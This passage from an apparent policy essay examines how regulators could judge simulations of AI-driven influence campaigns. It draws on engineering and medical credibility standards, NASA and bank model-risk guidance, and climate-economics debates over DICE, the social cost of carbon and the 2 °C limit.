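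The reply works less well when people adapt to policy. A regulator comparing safeguards needs a forecast for each one, and "nothing changes" can be true for at most one of them. Lucas accepts conditional forecasts, which he calls "entirely operational" in principle, but only if the model includes how people adjust to each rule instead of keeping their behaviour fixed.

Attackers are the hardest case, because releasing a more persuasive AI model changes what they can do even if no policy changes. A forecast that assumes their tactics stay fixed may stop applying once the model is released. It would be more useful to forecast what happens if no further safeguards are added and attackers can use any tactic on a stated list. Critics could then propose additions to the list.

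A developer can also explain away nearly any error in a conditional forecast, because some condition has nearly always changed by the time the outcome is known. To prevent this, the developer could state in advance which changes would void the forecast and how anyone could detect them. Economic forecasters also get frequent new data, and Lucas attributes much of their short-term success to constantly adjusting their models to recent errors. A developer with one or two well-measured campaigns to learn from can't make such frequent adjustments.

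## What engineering and medical regulators require of a model

Makers of medical devices, space engineers and large banks also use models to make high-stakes decisions, and the bodies that oversee them have written down how to judge whether a model is good enough. These bodies all assess a model's credibility for a particular decision rather than in general, and they require better evidence when the decision could do more harm.

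The clearest procedure is V&V 40 (V&V stands for "verification and validation"), a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published as *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). That edition was still current in June 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a framework based on V&V 40 to manufacturers who submit simulations as evidence about a device.

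### From a question to a credibility goal

In 2026 ASME added a worked example, *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), about the tibial tray, a plate that surgeons fix to the top of the shinbone in a knee replacement. The manufacturer has to show that the tray will not crack after years of walking. Instead of putting every size through a fatigue test, it uses a simulation to find the size most likely to fail and tests that one. Suppose the tray comes in eight sizes. The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

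1. The manufacturer states the question of interest, which is the decision it has to make. Here the question is whether every size will survive the loads in a patient's knee.
2. It defines the context of use, meaning the exact question the model is to answer and the part its output plays in the decision. The simulation ranks the eight sizes by the highest stress in the metal, and a laboratory test of the worst size then settles whether the tray is strong enough.
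3. It assesses the model risk, which is the risk that the model will lead to a harmful wrong decision. This combines the model's influence (how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence) with the consequence of a wrong decision. The tray simulation has a moderate influence, because a laboratory test follows, but that test would not reveal that the simulation had picked the wrong size. If a weaker size then broke in a patient, the patient would need another operation.
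4. It sets credibility goals, which specify how good each kind of evidence has to be, given the model risk. One goal might be that simulated and measured strain differ by less than 10 percent in three of the sizes.
5. It gathers the evidence and compares it with the goals. If the evidence falls short, the manufacturer can improve the model, collect more data or give the model a smaller part in the decision.

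The tray simulation only ranks the tray sizes. The fatigue test shows whether the worst size is good enough in absolute terms, a check that a ranking of AI models lacks. If the manufacturer wanted to skip the fatigue test, the simulation would have to predict how many steps the tray can withstand. It would then have much more influence on the decision, and evidence that was good enough for choosing a size would no longer be enough.

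### Four kinds of evidence

Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. An engineer divides the simulated tray into smaller and smaller pieces until the calculated stress stops changing. A modeller could verify an agent-based version of the spread example by making everyone identical, setting R to 0.8 and using a population large enough that the message never runs out of new readers. Each first exposure should then lead to an average of five exposures, counting the first, because 1/(1 − 0.8) is 5. If the program gives six, it contains an error. With language-model agents, the modeller can check that messages reach the right people, but can't check how an agent changes its mind this way, because there is no equation for it.

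To validate the model, the manufacturer might glue strain gauges to real trays, load the trays in a machine and compare the measured strain with the simulated strain. The quality of the experiment matters as well as the closeness of the match, so testing several trays under several loads gives stronger evidence than testing one tray under one load.

Quantifying uncertainty means working out how far unknown inputs, such as a patient's weight, could change the result, for example with a sensitivity analysis.

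Applicability is how well the validation carries over to the context of use. A manufacturer who measured medium-sized trays under a vertical load has to explain why the model should also be accurate for the largest tray in a bent knee. Simulations of influence are weakest on applicability. The best validation results come from people answering surveys on their own, and a developer would need reasons to think these results carry over to people scrolling through posts among their friends.

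### NASA's levels of evidence

NASA had good reason to worry about applicability. It developed its standard as one of many responses to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, according to Babula, Bertch and colleagues in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a model to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had struck it. The model had been tested only on far smaller pieces. It predicted severe damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. A developer who simulates an AI system more persuasive than any before it extrapolates in much the same way, and may be just as tempted to explain away an alarming result.

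NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grades a model's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision on five levels each, and combines the two grades in a matrix with red, yellow and green zones. Models in the red zone are clear candidates for following the whole standard. In the yellow zone, managers and a technical authority decide together whether to apply it, and in the green zone there is no pressing reason to. A model that is the only basis for a decision is in the red zone if the consequence is moderate or worse, while a model with only a minor influence is never in the red zone, even if a wrong decision would be catastrophic.

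A simulation's influence depends on what else the decision-maker knows. NASA calls it "controlling" if there are no data on the real system or a similar one and no other model, and "significant" if there are ample data on similar systems or credible results from another model. It is "moderate" if there are also limited data on the real system. A developer can therefore reduce a simulation's influence by collecting other evidence.

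NASA then rates the evidence from 0 (insufficient) to 4 on each of eleven factors, five for how the model was developed and six for how it is used. The table shows the levels for validation and one possible way to apply them to influence campaigns.

| Level | What NASA requires | What it might mean for a campaign simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clear statement of the problem and a sound conceptual model | The modeller explains why people share messages and change beliefs |
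| 2 | Some important outputs match data from a representative system | The simulation matches the spread of ordinary posts |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its operating range | It matches m, p and d in real campaigns of this kind, on a comparable platform |
| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, over the whole range | It matches campaigns that use the new AI model, including the largest |

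No simulation can reach level 4 before the AI model's release. NASA also accepts agreement with a more detailed model in place of measurements, but only if that model has reached the level in question. A modeller therefore cannot validate a simple simulation against a detailed one with language-model agents unless someone has compared the detailed one with real people.

NASA's rule that assessors should not combine the ratings would be particularly useful to a regulator of AI. Without it, a developer with excellent software and thorough paperwork could report a good average for a simulation that nobody has validated.

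The other concerns what counts as a match. The uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the data must at least overlap, but a vague model passes that test easily. The range of 2,000 to 500,000 in the spread example overlaps with almost anything investigators might measure. NASA therefore also requires specific criteria for a favourable comparison. A regulator could demand, for example, that the simulated Y be within 30 percent of the measured Y.

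### Independent challenge and monitoring in banks

US bank regulators have extensive experience with models of human behaviour, such as those that predict whether borrowers will repay. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was the standard reference for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The text of the new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model, including decisions that use a sound model for the wrong purpose.

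The regulators want models to face "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts. The challengers need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. In AI, standing may be the hardest of these to secure. A developer might pay a competent, independent academic to review a campaign simulation, but the developer can ignore the review unless the academic has the power to delay the release.

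NASA also values outside review, and at its highest level the reviewers reproduce the validation results themselves. Banks focus more on what happens after a model goes into use. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the 2011 guidance already named conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring as core elements of validation. Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened. Monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

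Banks can do this because many of their outcomes arrive quickly. Suppose a bank's model implies that losses will exceed a certain amount on 1 percent of days, but the true figure is 5 percent. Losses will then exceed that amount on about 12 of the year's 250 trading days, instead of two or three, and the bank will notice. A developer whose simulation implies that one campaign in a hundred will exceed 50,000 lasting changes has far less evidence to check it against. If investigators measured 20 campaigns, the chance that none exceeded the limit would be 82 percent if the simulation were right, but still 36 percent if the true figure were one in twenty.

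When a bank urgently needs a model that hasn't been fully validated, the Federal Reserve suggests explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI regulator could take the same approach, for instance by allowing a developer to rely on an unvalidated simulation only for a small release.

The Federal Reserve also recommends assessing the risk from all of a bank's models together, because models that share assumptions or data can fail at the same time. Simulations built on the same language model can also fail together.

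However, the new guidance is a weak precedent for binding rules. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face criticism merely for not complying. It is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also leaves out generative AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, though they planned to ask the public for information about it. American Banker complains that the omission leaves bankers to sort out many of the questions themselves.

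The guidance would cover few simulations of AI influence even if it applied to AI developers. The agencies exclude generative AI, which includes language-model agents, and simple arithmetic, which includes the formula for the spread example. A traditional agent-based model might be covered.

### One simulation in three contexts of use

Suppose a developer has built an agent-based version of the spread example. The table gives its ratings on NASA's scales for three contexts of use. These are judgements, and someone else might reasonably move some of them by a level.

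| | Suggesting risks to study | Ranking safeguards A and B | Declaring an AI model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Minor | Significant | Significant or controlling |
| Consequence of an error | Minor | Moderate | Significant or catastrophic |
| NASA zone | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Evidence required | A stated mechanism, and results that do not depend on one run or prompt | R on the platform concerned, and the effect of A on R | Level 3 validation of m, p and d, with independent review |
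| Evidence that exists | Mostly available or cheap to produce | A few comparisons of simulated and real sharing | Good data on conversations, very little on whole campaigns |

When the simulation only suggests risks to study, its influence is minor because researchers can also draw on incident reports and interviews. The consequence of a wrong suggestion is also minor, since it leads to one unnecessary study. But if the developer dropped a risk because it looked small in the simulation, people could be harmed by something nobody was studying. The context of use should therefore state that the simulation may add to the list of risks to study but not remove any from it.

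Dave and colleagues have done something close to this for their simulation of the AI market. Their main finding was that keeping test questions private brings most test scores closer to users' satisfaction but moves a few further away. They asked whether the simulation is a reasonable setting for experiments and whether this finding holds up, drawing on a verification and validation framework by Robert Sargent, a simulation researcher whose early work NASA also lists among its references. They present the finding as a hypothesis for others to test, so the evidence seems proportionate to the claim.

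Ranking safeguards requires more evidence, but only about some of the inputs. Safeguard B, which halves the first exposures, is better than A, which cuts R, whenever R is below 0.83, whatever the values of S, p and d. The regulator therefore needs to know R and A's effect on it. Language models are best at predicting the effects of single messages, which would help to estimate p, but there is much less evidence about R or A's effect on it.

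The credibility goal for R depends on how close R is to 0.83. If the estimate from a platform's data is 0.6, the true value could be 38 percent higher and B would still be the better choice. If the estimate is 0.8, a true value just over 4 percent higher would reverse the ranking. The same simulation can therefore be good enough for one platform and not for another.

The simulation's influence is "significant" only if the regulator has ample data on similar safeguards elsewhere or another credible model. Without either, the simulation would control the decision and move into the red zone. A trial that limited forwarding for some randomly chosen groups of users would measure the effect of A and give the regulator evidence besides the simulation.

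Declaring an AI model below the threshold falls in the red zone on any plausible rating. Persuasion trials provide independent evidence about p, but nobody has observed a campaign that uses the new model, so the conclusion rests largely on the simulation. If the conclusion is wrong, the developer releases a model with too few safeguards, and developers and regulators treat the resulting harm as severe.

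The evidence falls furthest short here. Even in the earlier case, where p is only 0.005, Y could reach the limit in a community where R is 0.95. The developer would therefore have to show that R stays below 0.95 wherever a campaign might spread, including the communities that share the most. Existing validation studies mostly compare averages, so they provide little evidence about such communities.

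A developer could still reduce the simulation's influence by releasing the AI model to a limited number of users and measuring how people share what it writes. If the developer also had ample data on similar past campaigns, the influence would fall to "moderate". The simulation would then move to the yellow zone if the consequence of an error is "significant", but stay in the red zone if the consequence is "catastrophic".

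NASA lets projects adjust the levels to their own situation. A developer with the same freedom could leave the red zone by describing the harm as moderate, so a regulator should probably define the levels in advance, for example by calling more than 500,000 lasting changes of belief catastrophic.

### Whether the procedure works for societies

One objection to this comparison is that societies are harder to test and predict than trays. Engineers can calculate the stress in a tray from equations that they have tested for more than a century and that will hold just as well for the next tray. They can also load a hundred identical trays in the same way and count how many break. R changes with the platform, the topic and the year, and nobody can run the same campaign twice on the same unsuspecting population. People, unlike metal, can also change their behavior in response to a published forecast.

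The scope of the medical documents supports this objection. ASME limits V&V 40 to physics-based models. The FDA's guidance also covers mechanistic and other first-principles models, but not standalone AI models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A simulation with language-model agents would probably fall outside both documents.

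Defenders of the procedure can reply that its central rule, to match evidence to influence and consequence, does not require a model to describe a physical system. NASA (2026) says in its handbook that the standard is relevant to all models and simulations, whatever their type or discipline. The handbook's examples include statistical models fitted to data and simulations of random processes, and the latest edition adds guidance on AI models. Bank regulators apply similar principles to economic models, although borrowers and investors change their behaviour too.

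NASA also works with systems it cannot fully test. Many of its missions are one of a kind, and it says it depends on models more than most industries do because tests under operating conditions are limited. It concludes that it needs a more methodical way of accepting model results. A developer who argues that regulators should accept weaker evidence because societies are impossible to test is drawing the opposite conclusion.

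NASA can still test many of the parts, and testing them is the most useful practice to copy. When a model links several models, the handbook recommends applying the standard to each one and then to the whole. For the spread example, this would mean validating the estimates of S, m, p and d separately, then comparing Y with a real campaign. The last comparison is necessary because the parts may influence one another. For instance, the most persuasive messages may also be the ones people share least.

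Researchers have already taken such methods beyond engineering. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of systems that control insulin doses, though human trials still followed. Biomedical researchers have also written a credibility plan based on V&V 40 for an agent-based model of immune cells and molecules that predicts how tuberculosis patients respond to new treatments. These examples show that the procedure can handle biological variation and agent-based models. They are weaker evidence that it would work for simulated societies, because researchers can study cells in a laboratory and later compare the simulated patients with real ones.

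The reply about proportion seems right, but it does not help developers much. They can use the procedure for a simulation of AI influence, but the evidence is currently insufficient for the most ambitious context of use. A device manufacturer who lacks evidence can collect more in the laboratory, but an AI developer may be unable to obtain it before release, however much it spends. The standards do not specify what a regulator should do in that case.

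A regulator that rejects the simulation still has to decide, and might turn to a committee of experts instead. As Epstein argues, their judgement is also a model, and it deserves the same questions about past accuracy and applicability. The Federal Reserve says that when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its output with real outcomes helps to show how good that judgement was. The regulator could first ask the experts to forecast how several ordinary messages will spread, then weight their opinion about the campaign by how accurate those forecasts were.

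## What climate economics shows about thresholds derived from models

Governments face a similar decision about climate change, where they have to choose how much warming to allow, or how much to charge for emissions, decades before anyone can observe the result. Many have used integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the economist William Nordhaus has developed since around 1990. He won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2018.

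### How DICE produces two policy numbers

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe a recent version, DICE-2023. For each five-year period, the program works through four steps:

1. The world economy produces output from capital, labour and technology. This causes emissions, which society can reduce at a cost.
2. Part of the emitted carbon stays in the atmosphere and raises the temperature.
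3. A damage function converts the temperature into a loss of output.
4. People invest part of the remaining output and consume the rest, and the program converts their consumption into welfare.

The program then searches for the emission cuts that give the highest total welfare over all periods, with later welfare counting for less. One result is an optimal temperature path, which in DICE-2023 reaches 2.6 °C above pre-industrial levels in 2100, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. The other is the social cost of carbon, which is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does over all future years, expressed in today's money. For a ton emitted in 2020 under current policies, it is $66. A government that accepts this figure should require a measure that costs $40 per ton avoided, but not a measure that costs $100 per ton.

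Both numbers depend heavily on the damage function. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that damage rises with the square of warming and reaches 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C. Of this, 1.6 points come from published studies, 1 point from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 points from a "judgmental adjustment" for effects that the studies leave out. The function gives a loss of 7 percent at 4.5 °C, although Barrage and Nordhaus warn that it is not well suited to warming above 4 °C.

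The discount rate matters even more. It sets how much less a loss counts for each year that it lies in the future, and economists often calculate it as

Discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the yearly rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2013) compares two well-known choices. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2 to match market returns, which gives a discount rate of 5.5 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The British economist Nicholas Stern set δ close to zero on ethical grounds and η at 1, which gives about 2 percent. A million dollars of damage in 100 years is then worth about $4,700 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138,000 at Stern's. Partly for this reason, Nordhaus arrived at a social cost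 of carbon of around $20 or less, and Stern at more than $200.

In DICE-2023, lowering the discount rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the social cost of carbon from $32 to $485, even though the climate and damage equations stay the same.

### From 3.5 °C to 2 °C in the same model

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C. Nordhaus's optimal path at the time led to 3.5 °C in 2100, so his model, DICE, seemed to show that the agreement was a mistake. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* by updating the model's inputs one after another. The table uses Nordhaus's own discounting throughout.

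| Change, added to those above it | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.5 °C |
| Newer carbon cycle and temperature response | Just under 3 °C |
| Damage at 3 °C raised from 2.1 to 6.7 percent of output | 2.2 °C |
| Lower emissions of other greenhouse gases | 2.0 °C |

Two further changes, to the speed of emission cuts and the removal of carbon from the air, left the result at 2.0 °C. The social cost of carbon rose from $39 to $82.

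Hänsel and colleagues then replaced Nordhaus's discounting assumptions with those of 173 experts. With the median expert's values for δ and η, optimal warming fell to 1.4 °C and the social cost of carbon rose to $208. When they ran the model once for each expert, 76 percent of the runs stayed below 2 °C in 2100 and 32 percent below 1.5 °C. The social cost of carbon ranged from $17 to $520, even after they excluded the most extreme 5 percent of results. This range shows how far experts disagree about what present generations owe future ones, and the researchers stress that it does not describe uncertainty about the climate.

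This is good evidence that DICE does not rule out the Paris targets, but weaker evidence that the targets are optimal. The path for other greenhouse gases came from a scenario in which the world already makes deep cuts, so part of the result seems to be assumed. The damage figure is also open to dispute. Hänsel and colleagues changed it because the survey of studies behind the old one had treated related estimates as independent. They took the new figure, 6.7 percent, from the economists Howard and Sterner. Barrage and Nordhaus also drew on Howard and Sterner for an alternative run, but used 9 percent.

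Nordhaus's own estimate of optimal warming has changed too. It is almost 1 °C lower in DICE-2023, which has a newer carbon cycle and nearly twice the damage of the 2016 version. A government that had written the earlier figure of 3.5 °C into law would have had to change it within a few years.

The exact target may matter less than this suggests. According to Barrage and Nordhaus, the optimal policy is worth $120 trillion more than current policies, and a 2 °C limit is worth $107 trillion more. Missing the optimum by 0.6 °C would lose only about a tenth of the benefit. A regulator could check whether a manipulation threshold shows the same pattern. If thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 for p (the chance that an exposure changes a belief) led to nearly the same total of harm and cost, the choice between them would matter little. But the DICE result depends on the assumption that damage rises smoothly,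 and some critics think it could rise abruptly.

### The official American values

US agencies have used the social cost of carbon to judge regulations since a court ruling in 2008. The table shows the main official values, which are not strictly comparable because they are in dollars of different years and apply to emissions in different years.

| Period | Value per ton | Discount rate | Reason for the change |
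|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | First value for the whole government, from three models including DICE |
| 2013 | $33 | 3% | New versions of the same models |
| First Trump administration | $1 to $7 | 3% to 7% | Damage outside the US excluded, and less weight on the future |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Return to the earlier estimates, adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | Lower discount rate and newer research on climate, damage and growth |

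Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated, Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) gives the last three values. The fall to single figures came from a choice officials made about whose losses count and how much the future matters, not from any discovery about the climate.

The $190 came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), while the working group behind the $51 was still preparing its own update. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* defends the lower discount rate because market interest rates have changed since officials calculated the 3 percent in 2003, and because economic research now supports 2 percent. In DICE-2023, going from 3 to 2 percent roughly doubles the social cost of carbon. If the same held for the official models, the discount rate alone would have raised $51 to about $103, and the newer research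 would account for the rest of the increase to $190. The EPA also published values of $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent, as listed in Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

The EPA was also responding to a 2017 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. According to *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, the report found that the official estimates no longer reflected the latest research and recommended improving their scientific basis, transparency and treatment of uncertainty. The paper presents a new open-source model that follows the report's short-term recommendations and puts the social cost of carbon at $185. The reforms made the estimate easier to check, but it is still imprecise, with a 90 percent range of $44 to $413. EPA (2024) says its own values still leave out many kinds of climate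 impact.

The new value did not last long. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group by executive order and withdrew its estimates. In May 2025, the White House budget office told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly requires it.

### Made-up functions and catastrophic tails

Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argues that we can learn "very little" from integrated assessment models. He gives three main reasons. Modellers can choose the discount rate almost freely, so they can obtain almost any result. The damage functions are "completely made up", without support from theory or data. And the models leave out catastrophes, which he considers the main reason for cutting emissions.

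He criticizes the damage functions partly for a case of circular reasoning. Nordhaus supported his figures by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which put losses at 1 to 5 percent of output for 4 °C of warming. The IPCC had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models.

Pindyck also doubts that anyone can pin down climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A simple formula for it is

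λ = λ₀ / (1 − f)

where λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks, about 1.2 °C, and f is the strength of the feedbacks. The spread example has the same structure, because its multiplier m is 1 / (1 − R). With f = 0.6, the warming is 3 °C, and with f = 0.8 it is 6 °C. Small errors in f therefore cause large errors in λ when f is high, just as small errors in R do for m.

High temperatures are also where the damage function has the least support. Suppose the share of output lost is 1 − 1/(1 + aTⁿ), where T is the warming, and a modeller picks a so that the loss is 3 percent at 3 °C. With n = 2, the loss is 1.4 percent at 2 °C and 11 percent at 6 °C. With n = 6, it is 0.3 percent at 2 °C and 66 percent at 6 °C. Experience of small amounts of warming could hardly distinguish the two functions, even though their predicted losses at 6 °C differ sixfold. This is another example of equifinality, and it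 affects the part of the model that matters most.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that limited data tend to produce probability distributions with fat tails, because nobody can learn the frequency of very rare events from a small sample. In a fat tail, the probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. Under what Weitzman calls the dismal theorem, if people are also averse to risk, the expected loss can grow without limit unless the analyst decides how bad the worst case can be. The result then depends more on that decision than on the discount rate.

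Suppose, for example, that one campaign in a hundred causes more than 50,000 lasting changes of belief, one in a thousand causes more than 500,000, and each further tenfold increase in size is ten times rarer. Campaigns that cause between 50,000 and 500,000 changes then add about 1,150 to the average number of changes per campaign, and so do those that cause between 500,000 and 5 million. A modeller who stops at 500,000 because no simulated campaign went further will leave out an important part of the harm. Although the size of the population limits how many changes can occur, it doesn't limit how much damage they do.

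Weitzman combined 22 studies, added the effect of gases that warming itself releases, and estimated a 5 percent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C. He called such estimates "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus replies that the theorem holds only in the special case of fat tails together with strong risk aversion. Weitzman accepts that the theorem is no reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who leaves the extremes out of it. That seems reasonable for large-scale manipulation too, since the threshold exists because of the extreme cases.

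### The number behind having no model

Defenders of the models can use Epstein's argument for writing assumptions down, and the history of DICE supports it. Nordhaus made his model available to other researchers, so Hänsel and colleagues could change its inputs and show which ones made his advice differ from the UN targets. Barrage and Nordhaus also found that several recent models give similar estimates of the social cost of carbon when they use the same discount rate. This suggests that the discount rate explains much of the disagreement, although the models may agree partly because they rely on the same studies of damage.

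A second defence is that refusing to use a model still means choosing a number. The US agency that sets fuel economy standards had put a dollar value on other effects of a new rule but none on lower carbon emissions, which it considered too uncertain to value. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the value was uncertain but certainly not zero. Global ELR's *Social Cost of Carbon* reports that agencies began producing their own estimates after this decision. The May 2025 instruction restores the earlier situation for many rules, because an analysis that leaves out the damage from emissions in effect counts it as zero.

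A committee that sets the threshold for p at 0.05 and will accept at most 50,000 lasting changes has implicitly assumed that S × m × d is a million.

Pindyck replies that false precision is itself harmful. He would have experts agree on plausible probabilities and sizes for a few catastrophes, as analysts did for nuclear war during the Cold War, and work out how much avoiding them would be worth. These numbers would also come from judgement, but nobody would mistake them for the output of a tested model. He treats emission cuts as insurance rather than concluding that governments should wait, and mentions the official $21 or $33 as a possible starting point for a carbon tax. Both sides agree that policy needs a number but disagree about whether a detailed model improves it. Others look for policies that work acceptably under many assumptions, an approach called robust decision making.

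### Where the 2 °C limit came from

The Conversation's *Why is climate change's 2 degrees Celsius of warming limit so important* traces the best-known threshold in climate policy to a 1975 paper in which Nordhaus thought out loud about a reasonable limit. The threshold did not come from a calculation of optimal warming. The paper predates DICE by some 15 years, and the optimum Nordhaus later calculated was much higher than 2°C.

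The limit entered politics in Germany in 1995, when the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a group of experts that advises the government, named 2 °C above pre-industrial levels as the tolerable maximum. DeSmog (2022) quotes the council's two grounds, one moral ("preservation of Creation") and one economic ("prevention of excessive costs"). A year later, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*, the EU's environment ministers became the first political body to support the limit. Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, traces the Paris goal directly to the German statement.

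Politicians have usually presented the limit as a scientific finding. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009, for example, refers to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. But Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) argue in *2°C* that scientists never clearly recommended the figure, and that the IPCC cited it as a proposal by the European Union.

Models still had some influence on the 2 °C limit. Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, traces the limit to rules of thumb that scientists and economists had used since the 1970s, and lists integrated assessment models among its sources. But Cointe and colleagues think the limit succeeded largely for political reasons. Negotiators had discussed other targets, such as a maximum concentration of greenhouse gases, but could agree only on 2 °C, which was the easiest to understand and the least directly binding. Science seems to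 have given the limit its form, while its exact value came mostly from politics. The limit has still been useful because countries can compare their plans and the measured temperature with it.

### Setting a goal and meeting one

Once governments have chosen a temperature limit, modellers can use DICE to find the cheapest way to stay below it, as *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* does. This is easier than balancing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The modeller needs to know the cost of cutting emissions and how emissions affect temperature, but no longer needs the damage function, which Pindyck attacks most strongly, to choose the goal. The discount rate still affects the timing of the cuts.

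Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 with limits on warming. To stay below 2 °C, the world would need a carbon price of $200 a ton by 2050, compared with $115 on the optimal path. They called a limit of 1.5 °C infeasible, because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. So even a model used only to find the cheapest way to meet a limit can give politicians a reason to reconsider that limit.

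An AI regulator could divide the work in the same way. It could settle the limit by public debate, then use a simulation to find the cheapest safeguards that meet it. Suppose the limit is 20,000 lasting changes and the available safeguards are A, which cuts R by 20 percent, and B, which halves first exposures. The table uses the middle values of p and d.

| R | Y without a safeguard | Y with A | Y with B | Y with both | Safeguards needed |
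|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25,000 | 19,200 | 12,500 | 9,600 | Either one |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | 27,800 | 25,000 | 13,900 | Both |
| 0.95 | 200,000 | 41,700 | 100,000 | 20,800 | More than both |

The regulator no longer needs the simulation to determine how much harm is acceptable, but it still needs predictions of how much harm will occur. A tested physical model links emissions to temperature, but nobody has validated the link between safeguards and lasting changes from influence campaigns.

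### How far the comparison with AI influence goes

The dispute over damage functions applies almost unchanged to social simulations. Counting lasting changes of belief is like measuring temperature, because someone still has to convert the result into harm. That harm may jump once a false belief decides an election, and, as with warming, data on small cases do not show what happens in large ones.

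The spread example also contains value judgements. To measure the lasting share, d, someone has to decide how long a change must last to count. If the cutoff is six months, a false belief that fades a week after an election is not counted. The formula also gives every changed belief the same weight, which is a value judgement, as was the first Trump administration's choice to give damage abroad a weight of zero. A developer could publish results for several such choices, as the EPA did for discount rates.

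The problem is easier for AI in one respect, because the effects of a campaign mostly appear within months or years. The choice of discount rate changed the social cost of carbon by a factor of fifteen in DICE-2023, but it hardly matters over such short periods. Investigators might also learn within a few years whether a forecast was badly wrong.

The comparison with social simulations fails at the core of the climate model, its physics, which researchers can check against evidence. Barrage and Nordhaus report that their simple carbon cycle closely follows the historical record of emissions and concentrations, and they know that it matches detailed models poorly for a very large release of 5,000 billion tons of carbon. When Hänsel and colleagues judged the carbon cycle in DICE to be faulty, they could replace it with one that the IPCC had relied on. Climate sensitivity is less certain, but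 researchers have estimated it by many methods, such as studying the response to volcanic eruptions, and the physics will be the same in the next century.

Economists who argue about DICE mostly disagree about values and how much damage warming does, but they share a rough picture of how emissions warm the planet. There is no similar shared picture of how beliefs spread, and nobody has a detailed, tested model of society against which to check a simple one. Two modellers of an influence campaign could agree about values and still disagree by a factor of ten about how many people it would reach.

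## Choosing safeguards that work across many simulated futures

Two modellers who disagree by a factor of ten about a campaign's reach face what decision analysts call deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A regulator could wait a long time for them to agree, so some analysts use simulations to look for a safeguard that works acceptably whichever modeller is right.

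### Two uses of a model

The idea grew out of arguments at RAND, an American research institute that advises the military. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, a British task force set out on a voyage of about two months. RAND staff who distrusted their colleagues' combat simulations challenged them to predict the war before the task force arrived. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight from a model was worth if nobody could trust its predictions.

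*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), by the RAND researcher Steven Bankes, distinguishes two kinds of model. A consolidative model combines existing knowledge about a system into a program that stands in for the system and predicts its behaviour. An exploratory model computes what follows from a set of assumptions, and the modeller runs it with many different sets. In the spread example, someone using the model consolidatively would report that Y is 50,000 in the middle case, while someone using it to explore would look for the assumptions under which Y exceeds 50,000, or one safeguard beats another.

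Bankes (1992) argues in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* that large simulations have succeeded where experiments can check their predictions, as with digital wind tunnels. Policy modellers usually lack such experiments but still build models as if the models could predict outcomes. They keep adding detail because it looks realistic, then run a few cases with their best estimates. Modellers who simulate societies with language-model agents can easily make the same mistake, since fluent agents look realistic and many runs are expensive.

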